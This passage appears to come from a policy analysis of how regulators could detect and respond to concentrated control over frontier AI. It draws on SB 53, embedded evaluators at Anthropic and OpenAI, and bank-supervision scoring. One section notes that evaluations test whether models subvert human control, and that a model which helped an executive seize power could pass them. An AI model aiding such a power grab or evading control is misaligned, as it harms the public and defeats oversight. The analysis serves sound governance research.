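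California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also evade control, help make a weapon of mass destruction, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a director personally ordered and supervised a model's attack on a defence ministry, the attack would have human oversight and might fall outside the definition. If it did, the developer could leave the danger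 out of its summary without breaking the law.

Companies have organised their reporting around similar lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, covers cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. California could, for example, add two numbers to the quarterly summary: how many people can use the strongest internal model without safeguards, and how many outside organisations can use it at all. Both would be easy to report and would give rivals little help.

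### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, outside evaluators gained access to information that no regulator routinely sees. A METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, putting in about as much time as two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed staff and studied private figures on benchmark results, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six METR employees now have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

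Anthropic's redactions cover much of the information a control-based trigger would need. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR could still say whether its findings depended on the removed material.

Inside access still exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this gap the most important part of the story. A regulator who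 had read only the public text would not have known how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training checkpoints and monitoring systems. It will publish two reports. OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
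- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training. It will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. It may not publish results about such models.

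Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as an employee. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

None of these evaluators has the job of measuring concentration. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns models that covertly work against their developers. A model that faithfully helped a chief executive seize power would not be working against its developer, so it could pass these evaluations.

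METR comes closest to having the evidence needed to compare companies. It has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how those two, Google and Meta controlled the AI agents they used internally. But METR's policy, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model's capabilities, or even which developer they are working with. Someone who has tested one company's secret model may therefore be unable to discuss it with a colleague who has tested a rival's.

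Merging companies sometimes appoint a "clean team", whose members may see both sides' secrets but report only agreed conclusions. A similar team could test several developers' unreleased models on the same tasks and publish one fact, such as whether any developer was more than six months ahead. Every leading developer would have to take part, voluntarily or by law, because the comparison fails if the closest rival stays out. Anthropic concedes that it often cannot judge its rivals' progress, so it might benefit.

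### A capability that nobody releases

Sales figures and public benchmarks don't reveal a model that its developer uses only internally. Testing before release doesn't help either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators used to receive a model shortly before the public did, although some of the worst risks arise earlier, when staff are already using it. If the developer never plans a release, nobody outside may get to test the model. A testing duty would have to begin with the first internal use.

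Evaluators also need to know that the model exists. They could compare the models a developer has disclosed with records of what its chips are running. If the disclosed models account for 900,000 of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents in use, evaluators can ask about the other 300,000. Those chips may be running failed experiments, but an executive could also hide a secret project by labeling it as something routine. Most of the people involved would have to go along with the label, though, and some of them might reveal the project.

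Under Transluce's current terms, the unredacted report on such a model goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question executives but belongs to the same organisation. The public sees only results about released models. This arrangement might stop a rogue employee, but if the board itself were involved in misconduct, no outsider with the power to act would have read the findings.

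Employees are the remaining source, and the law protects some of them. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It does not cover an engineer on another team, and perhaps not a safety researcher who reports only that five executives have reserved the best hacking model for themselves. That may be neither a catastrophic risk as the law defines it nor a breach.

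The chance that somebody reports an abuse also falls as access narrows. If each insider independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98% with 200 insiders and 18% with ten. A leader who picks those ten for their loyalty can lower the chance further.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On paper, OpenAI's staff can raise concerns through an anonymous hotline, and the company acknowledges their right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general, according to its website. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation to anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

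On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

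The public record does not settle who is right. The dispute was about contact with a safety evaluator, not about anyone seizing power, but it matters for a regulator who hopes to rely on staff. If OpenAI's account is correct, employees can lose their jobs over how they handle sensitive information, and describing an unreleased model to an outsider always involves some. If the researchers' account is correct, even authorised contact with an evaluator is risky. METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53's protection for reports to public authorities would not obviously cover a conversation with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety, though one case cannot show how many colleagues have since kept quiet.

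The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November also make staff less useful as sources. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps misunderstandings out of a public report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a claim that rests on one employee's word. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

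### Who may inspect classified use

A model's supplier may know little about what a government does with it. Anthropic could not see directly how the Department of War used Claude, and employees with security clearances risk prosecution if they reveal classified work to the public.

In the United States, the department's inspector general can examine classified programmes. The Secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security, but must then give Congress the reasons. An inspector general is also easier to remove than a judge. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

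Committees of Congress can ask for the same facts. Each year the department must report to the defence committees on its special access programmes, which have the tightest secrecy. For the most sensitive of these, it may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. For covert action, the president may limit notice to eight leaders of Congress. In these cases a few legislators, usually without technical staff present, would have to recognise that an agency had sole use of a decisive capability. They would also need to know that no one else had anything similar, which the agency itself might not know.

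Company accounts are a weaker signal, but reading them requires no clearance. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. This requirement now applies to Anthropic. Like any test of revenue share, it would miss a cheap contract for exclusive use.

Requests to hold back a model may leave no contract to inspect. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June, the same month as the order against Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. The officials and executives involved would know of any other requests, but no law clearly requires them to keep a record, and a developer that hopes for government contracts has little reason to volunteer one.

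## Setting the lines and combining the measures

A regulator with all these facts would still have to set a threshold for each measure and decide what to do when the measures conflict. Bank supervisors have worked on a similar problem since 2011. After the financial crisis, they wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They identify these global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) by measuring how much of the world's banking each one does.

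### How supervisors score the largest banks

The method comes from *Global systemically important banks*, one of the standards of the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors. Supervisors compare each bank with a sample that includes the 75 largest in the world. For each of 13 indicators, they divide the bank's amount by the sample's total and multiply by 10,000, so a 3% share is worth 300 points. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the score. The table applies the method to an invented bank.

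| Category | Indicators (weight in the total score) | The bank's shares | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad, liabilities abroad (10% each) | 2%, 1% | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities outstanding (6.67% each) | 2%, 2.5%, 1.5% | 200 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | 18%, 12%, 3%, 3% | 1,100, capped at 500 |
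| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) | 1%, 2%, 1.5% | 150 |

The bank's score is the average of its five category scores, (300 + 150 + 200 + 500 + 150) / 5 = 260. A bank counts as a G-SIB from 130 points and must then hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The rate rises to 1.5% from 230 points, 2% from 330, 2.5% from 430 and 3.5% from 530. At 260 points, the invented bank would need an extra 1.5%, or $15 billion if it had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

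Without the cap on substitutability, it would score 380 and need $20 billion. Substitutability measures how hard a bank's services would be to replace. The Basel Committee capped this category because it affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. But a category capped at 500 can add only 100 points to the total, so a bank that handled every payment in the world and did almost nothing else would fall short of the cut-off, and supervisors would have to add it by their own judgment.

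The list published on November 25, 2026 has 29 banks, according to 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the 2.5% band, and the 3.5% band is empty. If a bank moved into the 3.5% band, the Committee would add a higher one, so that banks would always face a higher capital requirement if they kept growing.

### A fixed number or a relative one

The Basel score is relative, because it depends on what other banks do. The United States adds a second score, calculated by multiplying most of a bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, and the bank must meet the larger of the two resulting surcharges. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the fixed scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18% in total between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their relative scores fell by 3%. The banks had grown in dollars but not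 relative to other large banks.

The Federal Reserve regards systemic risk as inherently relative. It proposes to divide the fixed coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for economic growth. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from a lobby group for the largest American banks, argues for going further. It estimates that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3% under the proposal and to 1.7% with a full adjustment for growth. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, opposes any cut and wants higher requirements. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that the gap between American and Basel surcharges has become the widest on record. The Federal Reserve still had not finished the rule on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal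 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

A fixed line would go out of date much faster in AI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have been above a line of one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Meta and SpaceXAI would not. If all five then tripled their chips, all five would be above the line, although their relative positions would not have changed. A trigger about control should therefore use shares and leads.

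A weakness of relative lines is that a company that understates its own size changes every other company's result. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) reports evidence of "window-dressing", in which banks briefly shrink some of their positions at the end of the year, when supervisors take the measurement. Suppose two banks each hold 10 units out of a world total of 100, and one of them hides 4. Its share falls to 6.25%, and the other bank's share rises to 10.4%.

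Three industry associations (GFMA, IIF and ISDA) replied jointly that the evidence was not robust. But the Federal Reserve has also noticed that American banks' fixed scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year-end. It and the Basel Committee both propose to replace most year-end figures with averages over the year.

AI developers could lower their reported share of computing power by leasing out chips just before the reporting date. A company with 40% of a country's computing power might lease some of it to customers for the last week of December and report 25% at year-end. Its weekly average over the year would still be 39.7%.

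### One measure or several

The Basel Committee uses many indicators because a bank can be dangerous in several ways, and because it considers a broad set more robust than a few market figures. It averages them, so a low score in one category offsets a high score in another. Averaging would work badly for AI. If each of the five control measures were scored from 0 to 100, a developer that alone holds a powerful hacking model might score 100 on exclusive access and 20 on the other four, for an average of 36. It would rank below an ordinary developer that scored 40 on every measure.

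A regulator could instead set a line for each measure and decide how many a developer must cross. If the conditions are alternative, crossing any one line is enough. Under American rules, for example, a bank with at least $100 billion in assets moves into a stricter category if its assets reach $250 billion or if any one of three other measures, such as short-term funding from financial markets, reaches $75 billion. If the conditions are cumulative, the developer must cross every line, as with the size and reach tests for gatekeepers in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

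The choice trades false alarms against missed dangerous developers. Suppose each of five measures has a 10% chance of firing for a harmless developer and a 30% chance of missing a dangerous one, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.2% |
| Any two of five | 8% | 3% |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% |

A two-of-five rule looks like a good compromise, but the measures' errors would not be independent. A developer that kept a model secret could defeat the market-share, lead and exclusive-access measures at once, so a regulator should expect the first two rules to miss more often than the table suggests.

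### An automatic duty or a presumption

A line can impose a duty automatically, or it can create a presumption that the company may rebut, as in merger law and the Digital Markets Act. The Basel method is close to automatic, because supervisors apply the formula first and may then propose changes only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence.

They also guard against favouritism. A supervisor who wants to lower the requirement for a bank from its own country needs a stronger justification than one who wants to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. An international rule on frontier AI could include a similar safeguard, since a government might well want an exemption for its own national project.

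Rebuttal also takes time. If a company can spend a year contesting a presumption, a nine-month lead will have ended before anyone decides whether it met the trigger. One answer is to apply light duties automatically, such as reporting who can use a model, and to let the company contest only the heavier ones before they take effect.

### Separate lines for entering and leaving

A single line causes trouble when a company stays close to it. The Financial Stability Board's 2024 list moved Bank of America from the 2% band down to the 1.5% band (FSB, 2024), and its 2025 list moved the bank back up (FSB, 2025).

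Supervisors soften such changes by delaying increases. The higher requirements in the 2025 list, which used data from the end of 2024, take effect in January 2027, while lower ones were to apply immediately, according to Awesome Capital (2025). Slow entry and quick exit make sense for banks, which need time to raise capital. For AI, entry should be quick and exit slow. A developer doesn't need a year to start reporting who uses its models, and a two-year gap between the data and the requirement is longer than most leads have lasted. Quick exit would let a developer escape the requirements by falling below the line in one measurement.

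Setting different lines for entering and leaving would make a developer's status change less often. Suppose quarterly estimates of a developer's lead are 5.5, 6.3, 5.6, 6.4, 5.2 and 6.1 months. With a single line at six months, its status changes five times. If it enters above six months and leaves only below four, its status changes once. The gap between the lines has to be larger than the usual measurement error, which may be several months, so a rule might also require two or three low readings in a row before exit. The drawback is that some developers will owe duties for a while after their rivals have caught up.

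Smaller steps also reduce the gain from staying just under a line. Under the American fixed score, one point at the edge of a band can change a bank's surcharge by half a percentage point. The Federal Reserve proposes bands of 20 points, each worth a tenth of a percentage point.

### Four invented cases

Four invented cases show how the five measures work together. The lines are illustrative too: an HHI above 1,800, more than a third of the computing power that developers in one country use, a lead of more than six months, fewer than five outside users for more than 60 days, and one government body that is the only user or can bar others.

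- **Five similar developers.** Each has 20% of the market and 20% of the computing power. They are within a month of one another and sell their best models to anyone.
- **A hidden leader.** One developer has 20% of the market, eight others have 10% each, and it uses 22% of the computing power. Its released model is one month ahead, but for 120 days its staff have been using an unreleased model that is nine months ahead.
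- **A national project.** The state has merged its leading laboratories into a project with 60% of the computing power, three months ahead of the closest foreign rival. One ministry has been the only user for 200 days. Ten small firms share the commercial market equally.
- **A popular firm.** It has 60% of the market and 40% of the computing power, and it sells its best model to the public. Two rivals with 20% of the market each are four months behind.

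The cases that should worry a regulator are the hidden leader and the national project, because in both, a few people have a capability that nobody nearby can match or check.

| Measure | Five similar developers | Hidden leader | National project | Popular firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | False alarm (HHI 2,000) | Miss (1,200) | Miss (1,000) | False alarm (4,400) |
| Compute share | Quiet (20%) | Miss (22%) | Fires (60%) | False alarm (40%) |
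| Lead | Quiet (under 1 month) | Fires (9 months) | Miss (3 months) | Quiet (4 months) |
| Exclusive access | Quiet | Fires (120 days) | Fires (200 days) | Quiet |
| Single-client dependence | Quiet | Miss | Fires | Quiet |

Market concentration gives the wrong result in every column. Five equal rivals would check one another about as well as anyone could hope for in this industry, yet the merger-law threshold classifies their market as highly concentrated. Exclusive access gives the right result in every column, but it is among the hardest measures for an outsider to observe.

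If crossing any one of the five lines triggers the rule, it catches both worrying cases but also gives two false alarms. If the rule requires all five, it catches nobody, not even the national project. Requiring any two of the five catches both worrying cases but still gives a false alarm for the popular firm. Dropping market concentration and requiring any two of the remaining four sorts the cases correctly.

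That is a reason to leave market share out of the rule, or to use it only to prompt questions, but four cases built to separate the measures can't show how a rule would work with real developers. The results also depend on what the regulator can see. If it sees only public scores, the hidden leader appears to be one month ahead and to sell everything it has, so no trigger fires.

The popular firm is the most debatable of the four. A competition authority would have its own reasons to examine a 60% share. A four-month lead is a bigger advantage when research is fast, so a regulator that sets the line in months should shorten it when progress accelerates, or else define it as a gap in capability.

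### How to evade a combined rule

A company can escape a cumulative rule by getting below whichever line is easiest to avoid, but it has to get below every line to escape a rule with alternative conditions. The two-of-four rule lies between these. The hidden leader crosses exactly two lines, so it can escape that rule by getting below one of them.

A developer could avoid triggering the exclusive-access measure by giving accounts to five friendly companies that hardly used them, because these nominal licensees would count as five outside users. A better count would weight users by how much they use the model, with the same arithmetic as the HHI. If the developer accounts for 96% of use and each licensee for 0.8%, the effective number of users is 1 / (0.96² + 5 × 0.008²), or about 1.1. The figure would also be low for a developer that honestly shared its model with organisations that need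 it only occasionally, such as a hospital checking its software twice a year, so an inspector would have to look into low figures before drawing conclusions.

The popular firm might split itself into three companies with 20% of the market each. That would bring the index down from 4,400 to 2,000, and none of the three would use more than about 13% of the computing power. Bank supervisors deal with this by scoring a parent company and its subsidiaries together. But group accounts mostly cover companies the parent owns, and a founder could keep control of formally separate companies through special voting rights, exclusive contracts or loyal executives. A rule for AI should test whether the same person or group controls the companies, whoever owns the shares.

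A developer can rent chips to evade any rule that counts only those a company owns. A developer with 40% could sell three-quarters of its chips to a leasing company and rent them back, which would leave it with 10%. Counting the chips a company uses prevents this. It is harder to catch a developer that pays a nominally independent laboratory to train a model on the laboratory's chips and hand over the weights, because the developer never uses those chips. The contract between them would be the main evidence.

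A government could use an ally in a similar way. If the ministry behind the national project gave one account to an allied country's intelligence service, the ministry would no longer be the only user. A strict count of outside users, which leaves out anyone whose access the holder can withdraw, would ignore that account. An ally running its own copy of the weights would count, though an ally that relied on the government for protection might still not object to how the ministry used the model.

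### Whether to require a minimum capability

Measures of concentration don't depend on what a system does. A company that makes the only AI system for scoring amateur figure skating has 100% of its market, exclusive access and a lead nobody is trying to close. To exclude such cases, a rule could apply only to systems above a minimum level of capability, much as the American categories for large banks begin at $100 billion in assets. Systems above that level would then have to meet either any one of the other conditions or a set number of them, as before.

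The minimum is hard to define. Training compute would be the easiest to check, but a minimum of 10^26 operations would have exempted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they bring back the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, that a developer has a reason not to test. Some of the abilities that would help most in seizing power, such as planning a political campaign or directing a large security force, also lack standard tests like those for hacking.

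Any minimum might also exclude the government that Stead and Hobbs describe, which combines ordinary AI with a large security apparatus. A rule about frontier AI is probably the wrong tool for that danger. Laws on policing and surveillance would address it more directly, if courts can still enforce them.

A workable version might set the minimum at coming within a year of the best known model on any of several tests, including hacking, weapons design and automated AI research. It would presume that a system meets this minimum unless the holder lets an outside evaluator test it and the results show otherwise. The makers of an AI system that judges skating could rebut the presumption in an afternoon. An executive with a secret hacking model could not honestly rebut it, and refusing the test would leave it in place.

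Because such a minimum is relative, it would rise as the best known models improved. A fixed minimum would cover more systems each year, including some that anyone could download. This would mainly affect the compute share trigger, which would continue to apply to large companies whose models had become commonplace. The lead and exclusive access triggers would be less affected, since neither can be met by a capability that everybody has.

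## What a crossed line would require and who could enforce it

A threshold has an effect only if someone must act when a developer crosses it. The table lists seven possible consequences, from mild to severe. Their pairing with the five measures is illustrative, because no law attaches any of these consequences to a control-based trigger.

| Consequence | Measures it would answer | Harm it could do |
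|---|---|---|
| Notice to an authority | All five | Tells officials who has a capability they may want |
| Public disclosure | All five | Shows thieves and rivals where to aim |
| Outside evaluators | Lead, exclusive access | Adds people who could leak secrets |
| Limits on executives' private use | Exclusive access | Delays urgent work |
| Access for others on fair terms | Exclusive access, market share | Spreads dangerous abilities and weakens the reason to invest |
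| Limits on exclusive contracts | Single-client dependence, exclusive access | Cuts off money that developers rely on |
| Separation of businesses | Compute share, market share | Takes years and may break up safety teams |

A rule's requirements could become stricter over time. For example, a developer that alone held a hacking capability might have to notify an authority after 60 days, admit outside evaluators after 90 and limit its executives' use of the capability after 120.

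### Notices, disclosures and evaluators

Even a notice can do harm, because the officials best able to understand a report about a hacking model work for agencies that might want to use the model. A law could send such reports to a civilian office and bar it from passing them on for any other purpose, as US law does with census answers. Public disclosure would warn people even if a compromised regulator did not. A developer could give thieves less help by publishing ranges, such as "more than six months ahead" or "fewer than five outside users", instead of exact figures.

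The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire outside evaluators licensed by the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these evaluators could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

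An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. ARI would therefore pass all fees through a regulator-run fund and cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from any one developer. Neither proposal would have evaluators count who else holds a comparable model.

### Limits on executives and the board's power to impose them

A limit on private use might bar executives from running the strongest model without safeguards unless a second person approves and staff outside the chief executive's control can read the log. The approver could misuse this veto in an internal dispute, and the rule might slow the response to an attack on the company's servers.

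The developer's board is the quickest enforcer, because it has legal authority over the chief executive and could act the same day without proof of an offence. But its decision may not last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. As AI takes over more of the research, employees' threats to leave will carry less weight. That would help a board in such a dispute, but it would also help a chief executive whom the staff opposed.

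A regulator could impose similar limits from outside. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's internal use by "particular persons or categories of persons" if that use presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore apply to a single executive.

### Access on fair terms and the Google search case

A duty to offer access has to address price, because a developer could otherwise comply by charging more than anyone would pay. One solution is to require the developer to offer every independent customer the same terms as its closest partner.

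US competition law rarely forces a company to deal with its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest and requires courts to act as central planners. Judges are more willing to order sharing as a remedy after finding an offence, and the leading recent example is the case about Google's search engine.

Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, reasoning that Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints. He barred exclusive distribution contracts, including those for the Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to give qualified rivals part of its search index and some data on how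 people use the service, and to sell them search results for a limited time. He let Google keep paying for default placement because a ban could have hurt the phone and browser companies that depend on the money.

The order gives rivals raw material and, temporarily, finished results, but not the engine itself. An equivalent order for frontier AI might require the developer to provide accounts and training data but not weights, so the recipients would still depend on the developer.

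The case also shows how slow this route is. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and more than six years later the appeals remain undecided. In July 2026 enforcers asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn Google's permission to share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Google responded in October by asking the court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Both sides requested oral argument as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the trial court, Google complains that the enforcers are demanding more than the remedies order provided for (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

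### Exclusive contracts and break-ups

Judge Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts because it had broken the law. A control-based trigger could impose the same ban on a company that had broken no law. It might void any clause that gives one partner or agency sole use of a frontier capability, or a head start beyond a set number of days. Developers that pay for their computers through such deals would lose funding, and a defence ministry would lose the secrecy that makes some capabilities useful against foreign enemies. Exempting ministries would preserve that secrecy, but the trigger would then not cover the most dangerous kind of client.

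Separating a cloud company from its AI laboratory would reduce both companies' power over computing and sales. It would do little about exclusive access, since the laboratory would keep its secret model. Splitting the laboratory itself would create two holders, but both would start with the same weights, and thieves could steal them from either one.

US courts have rejected all three recent attempts by antitrust enforcers to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In a second Google case, a federal judge in Virginia ordered the company to open up its technology for placing advertisements but refused to split the business (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). The FTC also lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp,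 and it is asking an appeals court to revive it.

### MetLife and the right to contest a status

A sector regulator can act without proving an offence, but the companies it singles out can sue. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators. The council can place a company other than a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, a large insurer, for this supervision.

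MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation. She found that the council had departed from its own published guidance without explaining why. The guidance called for assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council had assumed the distress and considered what would follow. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018, a year after a new president took office. By October 2018 the council had released the other three companies it had designated.

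The judgment matters for control-based triggers because they also depend on assessing what would happen if something went wrong. Suppose a regulator declares a developer the sole holder of a hacking capability. The developer could object that the regulator never estimated how likely the developer's directors were to abuse the model. Nobody can estimate that well, so the regulator might lose. A legislature could prevent this by stating in the law that being the sole holder is enough to activate the trigger, much as the EU's gatekeeper rules rely on user numbers and revenue. The law could also state whether the regulator must weigh the costs.

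Fifteen months passed between MetLife's designation and the ruling. A lawsuit over a developer's status could likewise outlast the lead that prompted it.

### Fines and enforcers abroad

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules, withholds information, gives false answers, refuses an evaluation or ignores a Commission order. Such an order can restrict a model's sale or recall it from the market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

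For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, roughly what Anthropic was spending on computing each week in the summer of 2026. The maximum falls if a company keeps its best model for itself and so sells less. None of the duties these fines enforce concerns how many others hold a comparable model, so the Commission could fine a developer for refusing an inspection but not for being the only one with such a model.

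If a developer's own government won't act, other countries can close their markets or withhold parts of the supply chain, as the Netherlands could with ASML's lithography machines. These measures work slowly because chips already installed keep running. They are weakest against a military project, which sells nothing abroad and falls outside the EU AI Act.

### When rivals want to cooperate

Some responses work only if competitors cooperate, for example by testing their unreleased models together to measure a lead, or by slowing down at the same time so that nobody gains by pausing last. Antitrust law limits such agreements even when the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because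 it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying users across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies largely on what happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories about the competitive pressure that discourages any one company from slowing down alone.

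The subscribers object to rivals agreeing among themselves, not to a company slowing down by itself, lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. To win, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since US law does not punish companies merely for acting or speaking alike. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, but a court could still let the case go far enough for the subscribers to demand private messages.

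In the essay, Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety. Each has a point, because companies can publish safety research and give evaluators access without any agreement between them, but a joint pause or an exchange of secret test results carries a legal risk even when the companies mean well.

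A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop private lawsuits like this one. Congress could pass an exemption, but Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one, because they could use it to stifle competition. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement sponsored by the president. The government used this provision for medical supplies during the pandemic. The drawback is that it would put the executive branch in charge of the cooperation.

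A law requiring every leading developer to join a comparison or a pause would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

### What the federal bills would allow

Legislatures can impose duties without proving any offence, but they depend on others to enforce them. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while negotiating a sale.

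The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt a model. Other proposals would bring in a judge earlier.

| Proposal | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model | When a court becomes involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, which can come as late as day 45 |
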